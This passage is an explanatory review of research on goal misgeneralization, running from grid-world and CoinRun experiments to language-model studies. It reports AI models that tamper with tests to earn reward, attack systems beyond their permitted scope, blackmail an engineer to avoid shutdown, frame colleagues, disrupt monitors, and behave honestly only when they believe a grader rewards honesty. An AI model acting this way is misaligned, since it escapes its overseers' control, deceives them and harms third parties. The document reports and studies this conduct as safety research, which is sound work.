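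The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and chooses the harmful version wherever there is one. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, training can accept it. If 90% of the levels in use are distinguishing by a margin of 0.5, its average loss in use is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that training may accept such a policy, but it does not show that training will find one.

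The theorem about minimax regret covers any policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Whatever the mix of levels in use,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \varepsilon$$

The regret bound doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. The proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy could then play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst regret is zero. Any policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels. If the adversary misses the worst regret by up to $\eta$, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$.

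This nearly restates the objective, since a policy with almost no regret on any level has almost none on the levels in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that is near-optimal under every possible mixture of levels must be a near-solution for minimax regret. The theorem identifies a suitable target, but reaching it is the difficult part.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but turning left earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, and turning right does the opposite. The best an agent can do is choose at random, with a regret of 0.5. Minimax regret then gives it no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 on any other level, even one it could play perfectly. The coffee robot is in this position if it can't tell from its observations whether its owner values the vase. Following work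 by Beukman and others in 2024, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that keeps reducing regret on the remaining levels once the worst case can't improve.

### Three grid worlds

The team tested the idea in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, each with its own proxy:

- In *cheese in the corner*, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
- In *cheese on a dish*, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
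- In *keys and chests*, a version of Langosco and colleagues' game, the proxy is again to collect keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. The test used only distinguishing levels.

Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws new levels at random from the training distribution. The simpler adversarial method, robust prioritized level replay, also draws levels at random, but first estimates the agent's regret on them. It stores up to 4,096 levels with high regret and trains the agent only on those. The other adversarial method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the new versions with high regret.

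Both adversaries need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a practical estimate of that return, the highest the agent had achieved on a given level, and the exact value, calculated by a program that solves the maze.

With domain randomization, the mouse needed about 10% of its training levels to be distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in *cheese in the corner* and *keys and chests*, and about 1% in *cheese on a dish*. With fewer, it still did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so it had misgeneralized the goal rather than lost skill. Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun with only 2%, so the share needed depends on the environment.

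In *cheese in the corner*, every adversarial method was robust at a 1% share of distinguishing levels, and some were robust at lower shares. The most advanced combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero that the team tested, including one level in 100,000. In nearly every case, the adversaries presented distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, as intended.

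Training for longer was a poor substitute for the adversarial methods. In *cheese on a dish*, domain randomization gradually stopped failing at a share of 0.1% when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps did not match the results of most of the adversarial methods at 200 million. The adversarial runs took about twice as long for the same number of steps (80 minutes instead of 40 in the simpler worlds), so the comparison still favours them.

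*Cheese on a dish* also shows how much the learner's inductive bias matters. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the team normally used six grids to show the dish but only one to show the cheese. When they used one for each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra grids for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. This is a point in favour of regret, because designers rarely know which features their network will learn most easily.

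### When the adversary misses the problem

In *keys and chests*, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate compares the agent's current return with the highest return it has achieved on the same level. Suppose a good agent could open three chests on a level, but the mouse spends so much time collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now opens one on average, its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is about 2, so the adversary discards the level that the mouse most needs to train on. Because chests are scarce on these levels, the mouse is unlikely to correct the estimate by getting a high return by chance. ACCEL's greater freedom seems to have made the faulty estimate more harmful.

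This limitation is serious outside mazes because few real tasks come with a program that calculates the best possible result. An agent's own record will also be most misleading on the tasks it has never done properly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to estimate what is achievable, which would help only if that agent didn't learn the same proxy.

An adversary that uses level replay is also limited to levels that random sampling produces, so it becomes less effective as distinguishing levels become rarer and is useless when there are none. In the main experiments, the team limited ACCEL to changes that never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they let ACCEL move the cheese to a random place, it prevented goal misgeneralization even though the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

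That result is encouraging, but the designers had supplied a tool that could move the cheese. If a kitchen generator can rearrange mugs and cupboards but has no vases, even a strong adversary cannot use it to train the coffee robot around vases. Unlike worst-group training, this approach doesn't require the designers to know which feature is the proxy, but the generator must be able to vary that feature.

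Maps of the mice's performance also show smaller gaps. The team kept the walls and the starting place fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in turn. More advanced methods handled more of these cheese positions, but some of the trained mice still failed at certain positions.

### The two assumptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes designers can train the agent in distinguishing situations once they find them. They point to simulators and learned models that generate whole environments, which can cover a very wide range of situations. They also argue that the approach should improve as AI does, because a more capable system would be a better adversary. This is plausible for finding rare situations, but a more capable adversary doesn't by itself improve the reward.

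The other assumption is that the reward is right in those situations. Rewards are least trustworthy in environments their designers didn't have in mind, which is the starting point of inverse reward design. Regret is calculated from the reward, so any error in the reward carries over. If the reward ignores vases, breaking one adds no regret, and the adversary gains nothing by putting one in the robot's way. A reward that mistakenly favours a bizarre action in a rare situation is worse. An agent that sensibly refuses would have high regret, so the adversary would keep producing that situation until the agent learned to take the action.

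Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations and reward behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. They also suggest having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations if designers can't produce any distinguishing ones before deployment.

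## Recognizing that several goals fit the training data

If the coin is beside the right-hand wall in every CoinRun training level, no reweighting of those levels can teach an agent to prefer the coin to the wall. Even the minimax-regret adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested needs some way to produce a level where the coin is away from the wall. Without such a level, information about which goal is right has to come from the new setting. An agent can hand control to a mentor when something seems unfamiliar, or it can learn several goals that all fit its training data, find cases in the new setting where they conflict, and ask which one to pursue.

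### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a mentor agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one time step.

The agent asked when a measure of its uncertainty, such as the probability of its most likely action, crossed a threshold. The team recorded this probability at every step in ordinary levels and set the threshold so that, for example, 20% of these steps fell below it. The agent then asked on about 20% of steps in the test. The team did not penalize asking. They varied the threshold and compared how often different methods got the coin when the agents asked equally often.

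The agent decided when to ask for help using one of five measures based on its action probabilities. All five improved its performance compared with acting alone, by about the same amount. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed since training.

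The team then tried Deep SVDD, an established novelty detector. It trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. The detector worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw picture, where the coin takes up very few pixels.

However, none of these methods beat an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random requests worked much better than requests based on action probabilities and about as well as the novelty detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring help earlier, before the agent has passed the coin. The novelty detector also spread its requests over the whole level, but the researchers found no connection between those requests and the coin.

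### Does the agent represent the coin?

To see how much better an agent could do, the team trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. Designers usually couldn't train on the test levels in practice. Both policies did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

One policy saw the raw picture and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal features and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

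Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the first agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That is plausible for an agent trained only on reward, because a coin that is always beside the wall provides no information beyond what the wall provides. But the evidence is indirect, and the earlier analysis of a different CoinRun agent found a feature that detected coins. If an agent's features do leave out the coin, no detector that relies on those features can detect that the coin has moved.

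### When the mentor keeps control

Czempin and others (2026) ran a follow-up, which Plaut summarizes in his research agenda. In it, the mentor plays the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Their chart plots the agent's average return against how often it asks. A straight line shows the result of deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over, and a method is useful only if it beats this line. For example, if the agent alone averaged 8.4 and the mentor 9.6, handing over half the levels at random would average 9.0.

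Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks when the probability of its most likely action is below a threshold. In the other, it asks with a small fixed probability at every time step. Neither Deep SVDD nor measuring disagreement within an ensemble of networks beat the baseline.

Plaut et al. suggest that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually face. The ensemble may also have failed because networks trained separately on the same levels could all learn to run to the right, in which case they would still agree after the coin moved.

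Asking at random time steps worked for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. If the agent asks with probability $q$ at each step, the chance that it has asked by step $t$ is

$$1 - (1-q)^t$$

With $q = 0.005$, this is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. Random asking therefore mainly helps agents that have spent a long time on a level. An agent stuck at the wall almost always gets the mentor's help, while one that soon runs into the coin by accident usually finishes without it.

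The timer helps only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so the mentor can still go back for the coin. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. The timer would then often call the mentor too late, as it would for a coffee robot that breaks a vase in its first few seconds.

The new hand-over rule may also explain why action probabilities did better here than in the 2024 study. An agent that asks for help at the wall and gets one step of it has barely started back towards the coin, but a mentor who takes over completely can get it there after a single request.

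Plaut describes the methods' success as moderate at best. A coin is worth 10 and the chart's scale runs only from 8.2 to 9.6, so even the agent without help seems to have got the coin in most levels. That leaves little room for a better method to score higher.

### Tests in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent never interacts with the expert in training. In the test, it can hand control to the expert and later take it back, but using the expert's help reduces its reward. The experiments used a range of penalties, up to one at which an agent that always handed over control would get roughly zero reward.

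No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten.

The team also needed to choose thresholds without using the test tasks. They trained a weaker agent on fewer tasks, used the original agent as its expert, and kept the threshold that worked best for that pair. Methods that used this procedure performed best in 14 environments. The procedure requires some idea of how badly the agent will do in the new setting, and the team left out several environments where they couldn't make the setup resemble the test.

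Choosing better thresholds would not have helped much. Networks trained on the test tasks to decide when to hand over did substantially better in ten environments, which suggests that a single threshold is too simple a rule. In 15 environments, such networks also did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities, which fits the CoinRun result.

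But these environments mostly test whether an agent lacks skill, not whether it has learned the wrong goal. In this version of CoinRun, for example, the test levels are harder but the coin hasn't moved. An agent that lacks skill may well be unsure what to do next, but one that has learned to run to the wall rather than the coin may be quite sure.

### Training networks to disagree

A mentor who fetches the coin once has shown which goal is right for every later level. The CoinRun agents can't use this information, because they learn nothing from one level to the next. Plaut proposes letting them learn from the mentor's demonstrations. Another approach is to work out the possible goals beforehand, so that an answer can be used to choose between them.

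*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method of this kind for classifiers, called DivDis. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can classify them all correctly using either the animal or the background. DivDis also uses unlabelled photographs from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand and camels on grass.

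It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. The loss has three parts:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{task}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The task loss makes every head $f_i$ fit the labelled photographs. The second part is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs:

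$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

It is zero when one head's answer $\hat y_i$ reveals nothing about the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could rely on the same background as another head and give the opposite answer every time.

The third part compares the share of photographs a head assigns to each class with the share the designers expect. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled photographs, and the designers expect half of these photographs to show cows.

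| Two heads | How often they agree | Mutual information | Third part, total for both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the background | always | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both use the background, with opposite answers | never | 0.69 | 0 |
| One uses the animal, the other the background | half the time | 0 | 0 |
| One uses the background, the other always answers "cow" | half the time | 0 | 0.69 |

Only the third pair has no penalty. Without the last part of the loss, the fourth pair would score equally well.

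DivDis then ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree on them. A person labels the photographs at the top of the ranking, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, though in one task a single label was enough. A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels by looking at heat maps that show which part of the picture each head relies on.

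### How well the candidates work

Lee and colleagues made the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds harder by removing every training image in which the background didn't match the bird. In the group where each method did worst, DivDis classified 82.4% of test images correctly, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks classified 34.8% correctly. Using labels to choose between the ensemble's members raised this only to 36.0%, since extra labels help little if all the candidates have learned the same shortcut.

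DivDis also did well at recognizing tumours in images from a hospital that was not in the training data. It was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods that used unlabelled images. Its results for hair colour were weaker. On the original version of that task, it got 55.0% right in the worst group, while a rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels. With tuning for average accuracy instead, the rival fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

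DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the misleading pattern breaks. In the harder bird task, the unlabelled images included the combinations that Lee and colleagues had removed from training. If the new photographs also showed cows only on grass, heads that classified the training photographs correctly would agree on the new ones. DivDis also needs one of its heads to learn the right rule, which may not happen with two heads and many possible clues.

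### Concept extrapolation

*Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines concept extrapolation as safely extending something an agent learned in training to a new setting, and calls it value extrapolation when that thing is a goal or a reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claim in *CoinRun* to have solved the game's goal misgeneralization problem this way. Their algorithm, ACE, combines unlabelled data with the idea of training different candidates, but Aligned AI, the company that owns it, has not published the details.

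The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, where it learned which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. ACE used these recordings to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

The researchers tried two approaches. In the first, a "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two rewards. In the second, ACE showed a person two pictures, one that scored highly under each reward, and asked which was right. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 further levels.

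| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement, because ACE beat the agent that always moves right by 16.2 points, while the ordinary agent beat that same agent by only 3.6. The agents' behavior in one level is clearer evidence that the goal had changed. The ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall, while ACE went back for the coin.

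"Solved" is still too strong for an agent that misses the coin in 28% of levels. Without results for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, we can't tell how many of those failures come from a lack of skill. ACE also had extra training in the new levels that the ordinary agent didn't get, so some of its improvement may come from practice. The company that owns the algorithm ran the test, and it covered only one game. A Fortune (2023) article that discussed a fatal self-driving car crash also reported the chief executive's broader claim that ACE is much better at avoiding spurious connections, but a test on CoinRun provides little evidence about how ACE would perform on roads.

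The prudent agent's success also depends on the two goals being compatible, since an agent can look for the coin and still head right. If instead breaking a vase might bring either a reward or an equally large penalty, the two possibilities would cancel out, as the lava weights did in inverse reward design.

### What each approach needs

| | Handing over to a mentor | DivDis | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
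| Data from the new setting | none in advance | unlabelled examples | recordings of the agent exploring |
| Help from people | a mentor available during use | labels for a few disputed examples | one choice between two pictures |
| What has to go right | the agent asks before it does harm | one head learns the right rule | one candidate reward is right |

DivDis and ACE need much less of people's time, because one answer can settle a question permanently. But they require collecting data from the new setting before the system has learned how to behave there. Collecting photographs is usually safe, and letting an agent explore is safe in CoinRun, but a robot that explores kitchens before learning how much its owner cares about vases may break some.

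The coin and the vase also pose different problems. Every training level contained a coin and a wall, and both predicted the reward, so a method that looks for alternative explanations could find both. The coffee robot's training included no vases, so nothing in particular would lead such a method to propose a rule about them.

A novelty detector may have a better chance with the vase, because a new object can change the picture more than a familiar one in a new place. Danesh and colleagues likewise suggest that simpler methods often suffice when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the look of its surroundings. The detector would only need to alert the owner before the robot reaches across the counter, without predicting what she thinks of vases.

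## Whether trained behaviour holds in language models

In CoinRun, researchers knew what every training level contained, so they could move the coin and see which goal the agent had learned. Language models rarely allow such a clean test, because their training data are vast and mostly unpublished. A situation that a tester invents may already be in there. Plaut wrote in early 2026 that he knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models, and that as far as he knew, researchers had demonstrated it only in video games. (Gopher's needless questions, which came from a prompt, are a partial exception.)

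Testers could narrow the problem to post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and carry out tasks. Plaut thinks this may be more tractable, but a situation that is new relative to post-training may be familiar from pretraining. For example, a model whose safety training used only conversations has not been trained to run a company's email account safely, but its pretraining data includes many stories about machines that did such things and behaved badly.

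Later work has produced specific cases. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* describes a 2026 experiment that closely resembles CoinRun. The correct answer to the multiple-choice questions in its biased training set was always option A, so the reward was accurate every time, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. The experiment used one deliberately biased training set, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

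### A model built to generalize badly

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models whose failures they could control. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 1,500 example answers to play two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. The trained model played each character about half the time.

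The team then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding right answers. The model acted as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

A simple model explains the result. Treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$:

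$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ in training, and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, then gradient ascent changes each score $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Suppose Alice gets 60% of the A questions right and Bob refuses them all. With equal weights, the average reward $\bar r$ is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. The equation does not depend on what a policy does outside training, so Alice's refusals on B do not lower her score.

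They also prove that when several policies tie for the highest reward, training strengthens the model's initial bias by widening the lead of the policies that started with more weight.

The pattern held for other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when the characters differed only in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In another version, the tasks had dates. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 tasks. A developer who tried to fix failures by retraining on each year's tasks would therefore still have a model that underperformed on the next year's.

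The team put these characters into the model and doesn't expect natural failures to look much like this. But the experiments show that a model can lose all its accuracy on questions it is able to answer while every measurement on the training tasks improves.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of training can also spread further than intended. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to write code with security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of their 2026 *Nature* article. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Its responses to requests for philosophical reflections included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues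 call this emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. According to Nature Asia's English summary, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads.

The 20% comes from eight selected questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. That is still high for a model whose training examples were all about code.

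As a control, the team fine-tuned a model on nearly the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the code alone can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on the kind of author the examples imply.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests a version of this explanation on one 14-billion-parameter model. It identifies a set of directions in the model's internal states that exists before fine-tuning and appears to represent a misaligned character. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, which makes sense if bad intent is all the varied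 examples have in common.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the original model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. They describe the misalignment as broad but uneven.

A single percentage can therefore leave out a lot. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or its threshold substantially shifts the misalignment rate for identical answers. The usual rate also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. The paper proposes measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and pairing each harmful fine-tuning set with a matched harmless one.

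*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization together as kinds of unintended generalization. But the CoinRun agent's reward was correct, while Betley's model learned from examples of bad behaviour, which spread surprisingly far. Both failures make it hard to predict from a model's training tasks what it has learned.

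### From cheating on tasks to other misconduct

Developers are much more likely to reward cheating by accident than to train a model on insecure code by accident. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that agents often cheat in such ways, sometimes while mentioning instructions not to cheat.

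In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead models to behave badly in unrelated tests. They gave models information about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked.

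Outsiders couldn't check this on Claude, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used reinforcement learning to train two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming tasks with three deliberate weaknesses. They also ran the same training with the weaknesses closed, which is a good control because reinforcement learning might change a model's behaviour even if the model never cheats.

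When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. When the information about the cheats came from about 70,000 invented documents instead, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the four Olmo runs that used documents.

| Run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
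|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, one test contributes nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The larger Olmo model had lower scores than the smaller one but showed the clearest increase, because the smaller model's control run had also drifted towards misalignment. In further runs that accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat and its misalignment score fell.

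Golechha and colleagues conclude that their training produced cheating consistently but misalignment inconsistently. They also found that the documents raised the scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Some of the effect in open models may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from rewarding it.

With a stronger KL penalty, which keeps a model closer to its earlier behaviour, the larger Olmo model more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The team suspects that this might also explain why these runs showed less misalignment, since cheating that the model doesn't mention may be closer to a memorized habit.

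In a later and much larger version of this experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked systems outside its permitted scope to obtain an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model also gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader.

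Yet the model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or no way to score higher by misbehaving. The team found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. So a developer who ran only the usual alignment tests might have approved it.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It found three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth only in August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. The comparison with the starting checkpoint supports the conclusion, but the trained model had also undergone a great deal of reinforcement learning besides the cheating. A run with the same environments repaired, like the British team's control, would separate the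 effect of the cheating from that of the rest of the training.

### Inoculation prompting

If the spread depends on what the bad examples imply, developers may be able to limit it by changing the implication. Inoculation prompting, proposed in 2025, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected or permitted, then omits it when the model is in use. Training a model to cheat after telling it that cheating is fine should be less likely to make it cheat against people's wishes. Betley's security-course control works in much the same way.

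According to the forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, Anthropic's 2025 study found that such a prompt can stop reward hacking from generalizing to other misconduct. The method can work even if the model still cheats, so it is useful when developers can't find every flaw in their scoring. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve, and they recommend inoculation for whatever remains after developers have tested their environments and monitored training.

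Its weakness is that, to write the instruction, somebody has to know roughly what the bad behaviour is, just as somebody had to know about the grey patch in the corner of the digits.

### Training on reasons

Safety training can also fail because it didn't cover the setting the model is in. In earlier tests, Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training consisted of chats without tool use. The team thinks that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model fell back on what its pretraining suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

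The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so the team generated thousands and kept only responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

| Further training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 15% |
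| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1% |

In the last row's examples, a person describes an ethical problem and the model gives advice, so the model never faces a temptation or uses a tool. The set was 28 times smaller than the one in the row above. The rate went back up to 19% when the team left out the final preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, so the format of the examples did very little by itself.

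The model trained on the advice also had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on the dilemmas helped much less outside the tests they resembled. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training close to a test risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

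They also trained models on documents about the principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats helped a little, though the tools were useless for the task.

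This is some of the best evidence that trained behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but it is less clear that the reasons caused this. The instructions that produced the reasoning also asked for openness and respect for rules, and the rewriting step may have improved the responses in other ways. The team acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand why the methods work and doesn't claim that they would prevent a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward. Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models, with a finite set of tests.

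### Behaving well for a grader

OpenAI's deliberative alignment also relies on written principles, training a model to reason about a specification of acceptable behaviour before it responds. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported tests of whether this reduces covert rule-breaking. Such results are hard to interpret because models can often detect when they are being tested. If misconduct falls, the model may have learned the rules, or it may have become better at recognizing tests.

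In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the two organizations later found a way to examine part of this problem. They treat the grader's approval as a possible proxy goal and compare it to the wall in CoinRun.

To separate the grader's approval from the developers' intentions, the team fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as a particular way of writing a loop in code, while the developer $D$ prefers the opposite. The other copy gets the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use $f$:

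$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses $f$ in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A single copy wouldn't be enough, because the documents might make the feature more familiar or lead the model to think users want it too.

The team applied this to successive checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. The model was therefore becoming more sensitive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

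Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could finish the task only by using it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. The early checkpoint was much less affected. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

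The team checked the measure on a version of GPT-OSS-120B that another laboratory had trained to cheat. On one coding feature, that version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The measure also correctly showed which authority each of three specially trained models favoured on a set of short programming tasks.

These o3 checkpoints were not finished products, and the results don't show how much safety training would have reduced the gap. The results still make a good score on an honesty test harder to interpret, and the same concern applies to confessions, which models also learn from a grader. Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised as a critical kind of distributional shift. An ordinary test can't easily reproduce this shift, because a test is a form of supervision.

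### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

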